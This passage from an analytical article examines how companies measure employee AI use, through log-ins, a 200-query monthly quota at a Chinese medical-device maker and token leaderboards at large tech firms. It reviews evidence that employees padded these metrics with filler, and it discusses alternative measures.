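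Accenture exempted staff in 12 European countries and those working on US federal contracts. The company could therefore test its metric by checking whether monitored managers logged in more than exempt ones in similar jobs and, if so, whether they also did more with the tools after logging in.

Coinbase's deadline for engineers was even easier to meet, since a single sign-up could satisfy it. A sign-up deadline makes sense if the aim is to get people past installation, but the number of sign-ups is misleading if the company later presents it as evidence that engineers work differently.

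### Who gains from a high figure

Inflated figures persist partly because several people benefit from them. The manager who bought the seats wants to show that the purchase was justified. Mark Wittenburg, chief information officer of the city of Raleigh, told The Information that the city wanted to make sure people used the technology it was paying for, and that Microsoft had helped pay for their training. Adam Mansfield, a consultant who negotiates software deals for large customers, said that Microsoft sometimes puts tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars towards training for customers that order a lot of Copilot seats. The training may well teach people something useful, but it also produces a burst of active users.

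That burst helps the vendor at renewal. Young notes that software companies track each customer's seat activation and licence use to prepare for renewal. A customer whose dashboard shows 90% active users will find it harder to argue for fewer seats or a lower price. Young is promoting a rival method of measurement, whose thresholds have not yet been validated on real companies, but the point about renewals does not depend on that method.

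Executives also need good numbers for investors and clients. Nadella said on a call in spring 2026 that intense use mattered more than seat counts, The Decoder reported. But the seat total is still the clearest absolute number Microsoft has given for paid Copilot, and on the same call he pointed to a deal with Accenture for more than 740,000 seats, according to AI Directory. Accenture sells AI services, so widespread use among its staff helps advertise them.

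The customer's finance department has the opposite interest, because every idle seat it finds is a possible saving. It should agree on the definition of "active" before the contract starts and ask for the full distribution of days used instead of a single rate. It can also withdraw seats that look idle and see how many people ask for them back. Asking takes more effort than clicking once a month, so the requests are probably better evidence of who relies on the tool. The test fails if log-ins count towards promotion, because then even people who never use the tool will want to keep their seats.

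## A quota of 200 prompts a month and how employees met it

A monthly prompt quota takes more effort to meet than a log-in requirement, because employees have to type or paste something each time. They can still meet it without using AI for anything useful. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the Chinese medical-device company that required at least 200 queries a month. Researchers analysed the text and time of every query and found that 31% of those made under the 200-query target either repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work. The company later halved the target, and some branches switched months before others. By comparing branches, the researchers estimated that about 90% of the queries that disappeared after the cut were repeated or unrelated to work.

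### The price of missing the target

*The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption*, an earlier case note by three of the researchers (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), describes the company as a leading maker of cardiovascular devices with nearly 9,000 employees, including more than 2,000 in sales and more than 1,000 engineers. Its assistant could produce a market research report on a new country in a few minutes, and engineers could use it to look up competitors' technical specifications. The company therefore had some reason to think employees were missing out by ignoring the assistant.

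The notice of 31 March 2025 set a target of 200 "effective" queries a month, but employees could raise their totals by sending the same question again. The first-time warning applied only to employees below 90% of the target (180 queries), and the fine for falling short repeatedly was RMB 200. GameBusiness.jp's *「社内AIを月200回使え、未達は罰金」の結末* (2026) ("What came of 'use the company AI 200 times a month or pay a fine'") puts the fine at about 2% of average monthly pay, which implies an average salary of around RMB 10,000 a month.

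Suppose an employee has 50 useful questions for the assistant in a month and has already had a warning. Adding 150 filler queries to reach 200 saves the employee RMB 200, or about RMB 1.33 per query. An employee paid RMB 10,000 for about 174 hours of work earns that much in 83 seconds, so filler is worthwhile if each query takes less time than that. Pasting in an old question takes perhaps ten seconds, so all 150 would take 25 minutes, worth about RMB 24. An employee who knew about the 90% rule would need only 130 extra queries, each saving RMB 1.54.

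By the same arithmetic, employees have little reason to look for new uses of AI. If thinking up a real work question and reading the answer takes two minutes, 150 questions take five hours, worth nearly RMB 290. Unless the answers are useful, the employee would do better to pay the RMB 200 fine. A fine of this size therefore gives employees enough reason to paste in text but not to think up real questions. The example ignores how a warning affects an employee's standing with a manager, which probably matters more to many people than RMB 200.

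### Bunching at the threshold

If employees sent queries only when they needed an answer, about as many would finish a month with 199 or 201 queries as with 200. A spike at exactly 200 means some people changed their behaviour to hit that number. Economists call this bunching, and use it to find taxpayers who adjust their reported income to stay on the favourable side of a tax threshold.

The researchers counted each employee's month as one observation and included only months with at least one query. In 12% of these employee-months, the total was exactly 200, far more than ordinary work could produce. Only 5% had more than 220, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that people stopped at the target, because the other 95% also include people who fell well short of it.

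The spike was at 200 even though Gong and colleagues report that the penalties began below 180. Employees who stopped at 200 were sending 20 more queries than they needed to avoid a penalty. They may not have known about the margin, or may have wanted to be safe. They may also have treated 200 as a goal in itself, as the sales teams in Kuhn and Yu's study treated the points where their commission rate changed.

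Bunching at 200 shows that employees were watching the count, and an employer can detect it without reading anyone's queries. Bunching alone doesn't prove that the queries were useless, because someone might reach 200 by asking sensible questions and then stop.

The timing of queries also suggests that employees were trying to meet the quota. Spread evenly over a month of 19 workdays, about 5% of queries would fall on each day. Instead, each day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3%, and each of the last few days for 7–8%. Month-end reports might explain part of this rush, but ordinary deadlines would not explain why it shrank when the company lowered the target.

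| | 200-query target | 100-query target |
|---|---|---|
| Active employee-months exactly on the target | 12% | 11% |
| Active employee-months more than 10% above the target | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

The most convincing evidence is that the spike moved to 100 when the target changed to 100. Employees in branches that had not yet switched continued to finish near 200. A smaller bump remained near 200 under the new target, perhaps because some people kept to the old number out of habit.

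Monitoring software can look for such patterns automatically, but employees can easily hide them once they know about the checks, for example by pasting in a few prompts every day and stopping at 207. The medical-device company's employees apparently had no reason to be this careful.

### How the researchers classified the queries

A query counted as repeated if its text exactly matched an earlier query by the same employee in the same month. An employee who pasted in one work question 50 times would therefore have one work-related query and 49 repeated ones.

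To judge whether queries had anything to do with work, the researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro. It received each query along with the employee's position, department and branch and the company's line of business. It did not receive the date or the target in force, so it could not favour queries sent under the lower target. It put each query in one of three categories:

- **Clearly work-related**, such as how to plan a trial batch for a new production line.
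- **Generic or weakly work-related**, such as why a column in a spreadsheet no longer lines up. Only about 3% of queries fell into this category.
- **Personal or off-task**, such as a request for a groom's wedding speech, or a question about whether cooking fish in an air fryer destroys its omega-3.

The 31% combines repeated queries with personal or off-task ones. The researchers counted all other queries, including the generic questions, as non-repeated and work-related.

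Three people independently labelled a random sample of 1,000 queries to check the model's labels. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if labellers agree only as often as by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.87 among the three people and 0.82 between the model and their majority label. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, especially clearly and generically work-related, and those do not affect the 31%.

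The human check shows that the model applied the categories much as people would, but it does not test whether the categories identify filler. The model judged each message without the rest of the conversation, and neither the model nor the people checking it knew whether the employee had read the answer.

### How much of the use was filler

The 31% figure is the best available estimate of how much AI use under a prompt quota is filler, but it could be too high or too low.

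The 31% figure would miss several kinds of filler. A repeated query counted as new if the employee changed one word. The classification rules also treated a single-word prompt as clearly work-related if the word belonged to the employee's field, so a salesperson could have entered the company's product names as separate prompts without raising the figure. A sensible work question counted as work even if the employee closed the window before the answer appeared.

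Employees probably wanted to send some of the queries in the 31%, however. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so people sometimes repeat a question in the hope of a better answer. Personal use of workplace AI is also common without a quota. The expense-software company Emburse surveyed 2,000 professionals in the United States and Canada, and 61% admitted to using employer-paid AI tools for personal matters, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Should it be banned?* (2026). That figure is a share of people, not prompts, so it cannot be compared directly with the 31%. Counts and colleagues provide a better comparison, having found that about 10% of Copilot Chat use was personal. If a tenth of the medical-device company's queries would have been personal anyway, filler would account for about 21% of the total.

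Another rough check is that the repeated or off-task share fell from 31% to 18% when employees needed only 100 queries. Employees presumably still used some of that 18% to fill the smaller quota, so the company's normal level without a quota was probably below 18%. The 200-query target therefore probably accounted for at least 13 of the 31 percentage points. The classification also missed some filler, so filler plausibly made up anywhere from a fifth to well over a third of queries.

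These figures come from employees who faced a high quota and a fine, so they don't apply to workplace AI use in general. Filler should be much rarer in a company that only encourages AI use, and could be much more common where employees use agents.

### What happened when the target fell to 100

Employees complained that producing 200 queries took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters cut the target to 100. According to GameBusiness.jp, branches disagreed about whether the notice of the change was a formal instruction. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 adopted the lower target in July and eight more between August and December. The other 15 kept the 200-query target all year.

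This confusion let the researchers use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose employees in a branch that switched to the lower target in July averaged 100 queries in June and 75 in August, while those in a branch that had not switched went from 100 to 105. Use in the first branch fell by 25, but it would probably have risen by 5, as in the second, if the target had stayed at 200. The estimated effect of the lower target is therefore a drop of 30. The researchers made this kind of comparison across 43,678 employee-months, adjusting for fixed differences between individuals and for changes that affected the whole company in a given month.

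| Effect of the lower target, per employee per month | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.69 | −42.93 to −16.91 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −25.97 | −33.07 to −18.99 |
| Non-repeated, work-related queries | −2.72 | −14.23 to +7.48 |

The total drop equaled about 30% of the average number of queries, and about 90% of it came from repeated or off-task queries. For a company deciding whether to raise or lower a quota, this 90% matters more than the 31% because it applies to the queries the change would add or remove. It also matches the case in the incentive model above where employees under pressure add nine units of filler for each unit of real use.

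The method assumes that branches would have followed similar paths if none had switched, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Query counts in switching and non-switching branches followed similar trends before the change, and a branch's earlier AI use did not predict when it would switch. The researchers also shuffled the switching dates at random 1,000 times, and the shuffled dates almost never produced effects as large as the real ones.

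However, employees in branches that eventually switched had averaged 88 queries a month between March and June, compared with 67 in the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of only 42 branches may be too small to detect a real one. Branches also enforced the rule themselves, and those that quickly adopted the easier target may have become more relaxed about fines at the same time. If so, the estimates combine the effects of both changes.

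### Did employees lose any useful queries?

The study found no statistically significant fall in work-related queries, but it does not rule one out. The confidence interval includes a loss of 14 such queries a month, more than a fifth of what employees in the switching branches had been sending. When the researchers allowed each branch to follow its own trend over time, the estimated loss grew from about 3 to about 9, and the share of the total drop made up of repeated or off-task queries fell from 90% to 73%.

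The average also combines two groups whose work-related queries changed in opposite directions. About a third of employees had sent between 180 and 220 queries, close to the old target, in at least one month. After the switch, these employees sent around 39 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month and 20 fewer work-related ones, a drop of about 59 in total. Everyone else sent about 13 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month and 14 more work-related ones.

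For the employees who had been working to the quota, about two thirds of the lost queries were filler, rather than 90%. Some of the 20 lost work-related queries were probably a real loss, because employees who had tried the assistant voluntarily before the mandate also cut theirs, by about 15 a month, and they seem the least likely to have been sending them only for show. Part of the contrast between the groups could be a statistical effect, though, since people selected because they once had a busy month tend to be less busy later, whether or not the target changes.

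After the switch, employees wrote clearer queries with more context, which suggests another explanation. Each month, they made about 31 fewer requests for information or advice, but asked the assistant to produce something, such as a draft or a calculation, about three times more. They also sent 11.5 more queries a month that received the top score for relevance, which the researchers gave only to questions about a specific daily task, with details such as the product and the customer.

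A quota that counts prompts rewards splitting one task into many short questions. An employee who needs a sales pitch can ask for all of it in one detailed message, or ask separately about the hospital, the product and the competitor and get credit for three prompts. The classifier would mark all three as work. Employees had less reason to split tasks when the target fell, so they may have sent fewer work-related queries without doing less work with AI. The study cannot test this directly because it classified messages rather than tasks, but the possibility is a reason for companies to be cautious about using even a count of work-related prompts to measure useful work.

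### The 7% rise in sales

The company could measure individual output only for salespeople. In the eight branches with sales data, which had more than 500 salespeople, monthly sales were about 7% higher under the lower target than they would otherwise have been. The confidence interval runs from 1% to 15%. One unusual branch could have produced this result, so the researchers repeated the analysis leaving out each branch in turn. The estimate stayed close to 7%.

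The direction of the effect is plausible, since pasting queries takes time away from customers, but its size is harder to explain. After the change, salespeople sent about 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month. Even if each had taken a minute, that would save less than half an hour, or about 0.3% of a working month.

A second comparison in the study also suggests a smaller effect. Salespeople tended to sell less in months when they sent more repeated or off-task queries, by about 2.5% for every 100 such queries. On that basis, 28 fewer queries would be associated with a rise in sales of only 0.7%. This is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, because someone with few customers to see has more time to fill a quota.

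The researchers suggest that the end-of-month rush may have been especially harmful because it took time away from regular sales work. If salespeople close many of their deals in the last few days of the month, losing an hour then could reduce sales more than losing one earlier. Salespeople may also have resented the higher quota, or used the assistant better once they stopped worrying about the count. The data can't show which explanation is right, and the estimated effect may be too large by chance. The study is good evidence that lowering the target did not hurt sales and reasonable evidence that it helped, but it doesn't establish that another company would sell 7% more by halving its quota.

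In their January case note, Gong and colleagues wrote that salespeople who made many queries in total had lower sales. In the full study, that relationship was not statistically significant. The evidence was stronger for work-related queries, with every additional 100 associated with about 1.8% higher sales. This suggests that the assistant was useful to at least some salespeople, although busy and successful ones may have had more to ask it.

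### The case for the mandate

The mandate still had some success. The share of covered employees who had sent at least one query rose from 14.8% at the end of March 2025 to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. According to GameBusiness.jp, it was 72.7% by the end of December.

Much of the use also looked genuine. Under the 200-query target, 69% of queries were work-related and did not repeat an earlier one. Employees in the branches that later switched averaged about 63 such queries a month from March to June. Some of these were surely filler disguised as work, or parts of a task that would have fit in one prompt. But most employees had not used the assistant before the mandate.

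It is uncertain how much of this increase the mandate caused, because it began in every branch on the same day and left no group for comparison. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. That mandate also had a single start date, so its effect could not be separated from the effects of anything else that changed across the company at that time. The study instead estimated the effect of each developer's first use of AI, since developers had started in different months.

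The mandate at the medical-device company very probably achieved its first aim, which was to get people to try the assistant. More people would have tried it in April anyway as they heard about it from colleagues, but a rise of 31 percentage points in the first month is hard to explain without the mandate.

The quota did less well at making the tool part of everyone's job. After three months, about four in ten of the employees it covered had never sent a query. They had either accepted the warnings and fines or worked in branches that did not enforce them. Sending a first query is also weak evidence of adoption, much like clicking once in Copilot.

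The lower target seems to have kept this benefit. First-time use rose slightly in the months around a branch's switch to 100 queries. People who had thought they couldn't reach 200 may have decided to try for 100. A quarter of active employee-months under the new target had more than 110 queries, so a substantial minority kept using the assistant after meeting the requirement, although some may still have been aiming for 200.

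For this company, 100 queries was a better target than 200. The study does not show whether 50 would have been even better, or whether the company could have dropped the quota after three months and kept the regular users. The right number also depends on the job, since an engineer and an administrator in the same company may differ widely in how many useful questions they have to ask.

The logs covered only the company's own assistant, so an employee who did real work with a public chatbot and pasted filler into the official tool would have looked like someone who had no use for AI. That employee's useful AI work would not have counted toward the quota, and lowering the quota would have reduced only the filler.

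Another company could learn more from its own quota at little extra cost by introducing it first in randomly chosen branches, setting it lower in some than in others, and comparing their results before extending it to everyone. It would need to decide beforehand which results matter, such as sales or the time taken to answer a customer, because the branches with the highest quota will almost certainly report the most AI use.

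## Token counts and leaderboards

Producing filler takes less effort with a coding agent than with a chat assistant, so a token count is easier to inflate than a prompt count. In 2025 and 2026, several large technology companies ranked employees by token use or showed them a minimum they were expected to spend. Employees of Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon have told reporters how people there raised their numbers. Their mostly anonymous accounts are good evidence that padding happened, but not of how common it was. Even without padding, a token count would be a poor measure of work, because an agent can use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job.

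### Why the same task can use very different numbers of tokens

*FlowPlan* (2026) explains that each time an agent takes a step, such as opening a file or running a test, the model receives the whole conversation so far. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and every step adds 2,000 more, the model processes 10,000 + 12,000 + … + 28,000 = 190,000 tokens over 10 steps and 1.96 million over 40. Four times as many steps use about ten times as many tokens, even though the longer session contains only 88,000 tokens of distinct text.

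Most of an agent's token count is text that the model has already read. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues report in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) that the median agent call at the software company JetBrains sends about 400 times as many tokens as it receives. Providers charge much less for cached text, but caching doesn't reduce the token count.

The number of tokens an agent uses on a task also varies by chance. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had agents attempt 500 real software problems, running each of eight models four times per problem. The most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs of the same task differed 30-fold. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files. Accuracy rose slightly between the cheapest run and the next one up, then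 stopped improving.

Token counts depend heavily on the choice of model. Two of the eight models used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens than OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same tasks. These models date from 2025, but newer ones also differ. When JetBrains engineers began using a newly released model in July 2026, they used about 45% more tokens for the same amount of committed code in the weeks they worked with it. A company's token count can therefore jump because a supplier released a new model, even if nobody changes how they work.

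Human estimates of difficulty are only a rough guide to token use. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the tasks experts thought a developer could finish in under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The programming language also affects token use. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu, Anderson and Guha in which agents working in less familiar languages repeatedly wrote code that would not compile, and sometimes revised solutions that already worked.

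*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that describing a task carefully can substantially reduce token use on some tasks. An engineer who writes clear instructions may therefore rank lower on a token leaderboard than a colleague who writes vague ones and leaves the agent to interpret them.

### What a token count measures

Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks in the summer of 2026 and compared their token use with their commits (sets of changes saved to a shared codebase). JetBrains had no token target, so the engineers had little reason to inflate their token use. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. The researchers also sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Depending on the group, a week at the 90th percentile for token use had 39 to 240 times as many tokens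 as a week at the 10th.

Commits are an imperfect measure of output, since they vary in size and leave out design and code review. The researchers also tried counting lines changed and days with a commit, and token use still rose much more slowly than output. This is partly because people also use coding agents for other work. In a separate survey, technical staff reported using them for at least one activity besides coding, such as data analysis or planning, in 89% of their evaluations. Tokens that lead to no commit may therefore be useful, wasted or filler, and token counts don't distinguish between them.

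Much of the variation in token use came from lasting differences between engineers, and the heaviest users were largely the same people throughout the five weeks. A leaderboard at such a company would mostly rank people by how much they like working through agents. The engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th, so a very high total is not proof that someone is gaming the count. However, JetBrains makes AI coding tools, so some of this use may have been engineers testing its products.

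### Meta's Claudeonomics

The best-known rankings differed in who ran them and in how closely they were tied to an employee's job.

| Company | Who built it | What it showed | Role in performance reviews | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | One employee | The 250 heaviest token users | Unofficial, but reviews considered AI use | Closed in April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Not known | The heaviest token users | A 2025 email told managers to consider AI use | Microsoft later limited spending |
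| Salesforce | The company | Each person's spending and an expected minimum | Low spenders feared being flagged | Not known |
| Amazon | A group of employees | Activity on a coding tool | Amazon said none, but staff doubted it | Closed in May 2026 |
| Shopify | The company | Token use | Reviews asked about AI use, with no target | Became a "usage dashboard" |

Meta's ranking, Claudeonomics, took its name from Anthropic's Claude models. An employee built it on Meta's intranet, using company data on more than 85,000 people, and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". The Information revealed the ranking in April 2026.

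Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Gergely Orosz published the fullest collection of first-hand accounts in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Engineers at Meta told him that many developers were running an internal agent that used enormous numbers of tokens and achieved little. They also said that the people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, which colleagues could see because the prompts were visible to them. One developer blamed some service outages on careless AI-written code. Even if that is correct, the code could just as easily have come from people rushing to finish real work as from people trying to raise their rank.

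The dashboard went down two days after The Information's report because, according to a notice on the page, its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had decided to take it down and that the company had not asked for this, but Orosz writes that Meta abolished the ranking after a backlash on social media. Meta also had an official token dashboard for software engineers.

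Claudeonomics was unofficial, but employees had reason to care about their numbers. Meta assessed AI use in its 2026 reviews, and this could influence promotions and bonuses, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*. In September Meta told engineers that it would not use token counts or AI adoption dashboards to evaluate their impact. A spokesperson told WIRED that Meta had always judged people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in evaluations. *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that about two dozen employees dispute this in a lawsuit filed in July. They argue that the May layoffs disadvantaged staff who had been on sick or parental leave, because they could not use the company's AI tools while away. Meta rejects the claim.

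### What 60 trillion tokens cost

Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 708 million for each of 85,000 people. In the example above, a 40-step agent session used 1.96 million tokens, so the average equals about 360 such sessions a month, or 12 a day. The average is a poor guide to a typical employee's use, because a few people use most of the tokens. Even at JetBrains, where there was no ranking, the heaviest third of users used 79% of the tokens.

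Meta's top user used 281 billion tokens, almost 400 times the company average. That would be nearly 200 of the example sessions every hour, day and night, for a month. Real sessions can be much longer, which would lower the number of sessions, but one person is unlikely to have checked more than a fraction of what the agents produced.

According to Orosz, Meta's total token use would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens. Munis priced the top user's tokens at $5 per million, the lowest rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Meta probably pays less than list price, but Orosz suggests the real bill could still have been $100 million or more.

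| Assumed price per million tokens | All employees, 30 days | Average per employee | Top user |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $900 million | $10,600 | $4.2 million |
| $5 | $301 million | $3,500 | $1.4 million |
| $1.66 | $100 million | $1,200 | $470,000 |

The $900 million is best treated as a ceiling, because Meta may have negotiated a discount and because most of the text that agents read is repeated. Providers bill repeated text at a fraction of the normal price when it is cached. The title "Cache Wizard" suggests that the dashboard counted cached tokens too.

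Nobody outside Meta knows how much of the total was padding. Orosz attributes a large part of the cost to "senseless" tokenmaxxing, but bases this on conversations with a few engineers.

### Microsoft and Salesforce

Microsoft had a token leaderboard from January 2026, meant to encourage people to experiment with language models. Orosz found it odd that some of the company's most senior engineers were in the top five and that vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings were in the top 20. These people may have been using agents to build software again without setting aside whole days for it, and they may also have wanted to be seen setting an example.

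A software engineer at Microsoft admitted to Orosz that they padded their token count in three ways. They asked the AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, which took about ten times as long as looking up the answer. They had it prototype features they never intended to build, and threw away the results. They also used an agent for jobs they could have done faster by hand. Only the prototypes served no purpose, since in the other two cases the engineer needed the answer or the code but chose a slow and expensive way to get it.

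The engineer was fairly new to the company, worried about job security and did not want to be seen as someone who "uses too little AI". They did not care about reaching the top of the leaderboard. Removing the top names from a ranking would not help such a person if managers could still see who was at the bottom. 404 Media reported that Microsoft later introduced spending limits, but these restrain only the heaviest users.

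Salesforce set an explicit minimum in dollars. An engineer there told Orosz about a program on employees' Macs that showed their AI spending, updated every 15 minutes, and the minimum the company expected. In the spring of 2026 the minimum was $170 a month, made up of $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, another coding tool. Employees could also look up any colleague's spending on a web page. The upper limits for the two tools totaled $420 a month, but employees could exceed them by pressing a button, and some engineering groups had theirs removed.

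Salesforce developers reached the minimum by asking AI to build software unrelated to their jobs that they would never release. Someone who used AI only to meet the minimum would waste about $2,000 a year, far less than the average Meta employee's tokens would cost in a month at $15 per million.

Making everyone's spending visible could increase it. Many developers looked up what their peers had spent and aimed slightly above the average. Not everyone can spend more than the average, and the average rises as people try. If everyone on a team aims for 10% above the current average, the team's spending roughly doubles after seven rounds.

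### Amazon's KiroRank and MeshClaw

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week. That target alone gives developers little reason to use extra tokens, because they can presumably meet it with one request a week. But Amazon had also begun tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which draws on the Financial Times.

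In May the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were inflating their token counts with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents that can sort emails, use Slack or start releasing new code. Some employees said colleagues were using it to automate unnecessary tasks. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told staff token use would not count in performance reviews, but several employees believed managers were watching the figures anyway.

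KiroRank, a leaderboard built by a group of employees, scored people on their activity in Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Employees could earn badges that appeared beside their names in the company directory. Several told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the ranking. One did so after a manager said in a performance review that they were not using AI enough, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026). That employee, at least, had little reason to trust the promise that reviews would ignore token use.

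Amazon closed KiroRank in late May. The company officially said KiroRank had achieved its goal because so many people had become familiar with the AI tools. Employees told 404 Media they suspected Amazon closed it because it was easy to cheat and encouraged wasteful and expensive use.

Remarks by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, support the employees. He told staff that the leaderboard had been created with "good intentions" but had pushed up costs as people padded their token use, according to the Financial Times report summarised in HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he said. The official explanation could also be true, since a ranking can introduce people to a tool and then become a waste of money, but it left out the problem Treadwell described.

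Amazon also told 404 Media that KiroRank was never a formal or approved tool, and that the company does not require teams to use AI or track their usage, although it measures token use to understand costs. This is hard to reconcile with the weekly target, because the company has to count users somehow to know whether 80% of developers are using AI. Amazon has since turned to "normalised deployments", a measure of useful AI-written code.

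### Shopify's checks on heavy users

Shopify's token leaderboard, built in 2025, is the earliest Orosz knows of. In June of that year, Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, said the company celebrated the people who used the most tokens, provided they were doing great work with AI. Thawar also asked the heaviest spenders what they were using the tokens for, so anyone padding their count would have had to invent an answer.

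Shopify later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" so that people would stop competing to top it, although token spending still appears on employees' internal profiles. It also began automatically cutting off access for anyone whose spending jumps within a day. Employees can restore their access if the jump was deliberate. The cut-off has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's systems, but it would miss someone who inflated their usage by the same amount every day.

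Thawar has found the average price of an employee's tokens more informative than their total spending. People with expensive tokens have often turned out to be doing in-depth work. Leaving an agent running overnight would raise an employee's total but probably lower their average, because an agent rereading the same text mostly uses cheap cached tokens. If the average became a target, though, employees could raise it by choosing the most expensive model for everything.

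No Shopify employee in Orosz's account admits to padding. This is encouraging, but the account relies on the executive in charge of the system, whereas the evidence from Microsoft and Salesforce comes from engineers. The checks also did not prevent low-value output. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to spend time reviewing.

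### The case for heavy use

Some executives think high token bills are good value. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result, which Bosworth called "easy money". If so, Meta was paying twice as much for five to ten times the output, so its cost per unit of output had fallen by 60–80%.

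A company would be foolish to limit that engineer's tokens, but one exceptional engineer is weak evidence for how much everyone else should use, and Bosworth did not explain how he measured productivity. At JetBrains, a tenfold increase in an engineer's weekly tokens was associated with about 35% more commits. The plausible range is 7% to 109%, and even the top of it is far below Bosworth's figures. Commit counts may understate the benefit, but they would have to leave out most of it for ordinary JetBrains engineers to be gaining as much as Bosworth reported for his engineer.

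Jensen Huang of Nvidia proposed giving each engineer an annual token budget worth about half their base pay, so that AI could amplify their work tenfold. Engineers have no reason to pad their usage under an allowance, because they can leave it unspent. But days later Huang said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens, which made the budget closer to a minimum. At $5 per million tokens, $250,000 buys 50 billion tokens a year, roughly six times the Meta average. An engineer without enough useful work to reach that total could easily use up the rest by leaving an agent running.

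A long-serving Meta engineer offered Orosz another explanation. They suspected the company wanted more AI use because records of employees working with agents could help train its next coding model. In that case, some apparent waste would be an investment. The theory is plausible for a company that develops its own models, but the engineer said nobody had stated it openly. Padded usage would also make poor training material, because someone who throws a prototype away without looking at it gives no sign of whether the model did well.

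Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's rankings were unhealthy but told Roytburg that most people will not try something new without an incentive. A leaderboard may have been reasonable at Shopify in 2025, when many developers were still experimenting. By 2026 the case for one was weaker for software engineers at large technology companies, many of whom already used agents.

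Amazon's engineering leadership has kept a limited role for AI usage metrics. In an October 2026 memo, the engineer Terk Terkowitz called token counts a "deeply flawed" way to judge productivity but wrote that Amazon's AI adoption metrics still "correlate well with the outputs that matter", according to Osmonbekov. Terkowitz suggested that managers find out why a team's lightest users use so little AI and check whether the heaviest users' output is rising to match their usage. The JetBrains results suggest that the correlation may be weak, since engineers who used twice as many tokens as their colleagues made only about 8% more commits. Even if it is weak, managers can still treat an unusual number as a reason to ask questions.

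### How common padding is

These accounts are mostly anonymous testimony, and they are not enough to estimate what share of employees pad their token counts. Orosz quotes one engineer at Microsoft and relies on one at Salesforce. The number of press reports makes the evidence look broader than it is, because Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Big tech has a tokenmaxxing habit*, Roytburg and The Decoder all repeat the Financial Times's findings about MeshClaw. People annoyed by a ranking are also more likely to talk to a reporter about it. Agarwal and colleagues fairly describe the reports of inflated usage as "anecdotal".

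The employees' accounts are still worth taking seriously. Several employees were admitting to their own behaviour, and a senior Amazon executive confirmed that padding had raised costs there. The similarity of the methods across companies also makes the accounts somewhat more credible.

Even a reliable count of padders would not be enough to estimate how many tokens they waste. Suppose that 5% of employees pad, and that each uses 20 times as many tokens as a colleague who doesn't. Filler would then make up about half of all tokens, even though 95% of employees used AI honestly. The share of queries that were repeated or off-task at the Chinese medical-device company, 31%, can't be used to estimate the share of tokens wasted, because employees there had to submit each query themselves.

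Meta could come much closer to an answer, because it keeps its employees' prompts. Reviewers could read a random sample of agent sessions, weighted by tokens used, and ask the employees what they did with the results. They would have to convince employees that their replies would not affect anyone's performance review.

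## Code counts, deployments, spending caps and other replacements for token counts

Reviewing agent sessions by hand is slow, so companies have looked for numbers that are harder to inflate than token counts. Some measure how much of their code AI wrote, or how often their teams release software. Others cap spending, or ignore AI use and judge employees by results. Leaving an agent running overnight does little to raise a count of finished work, but developers can still raise the count by splitting work into smaller pieces. Spending caps limit the most extravagant waste but can also stop useful work.

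### The share of code written by AI

On 22 April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

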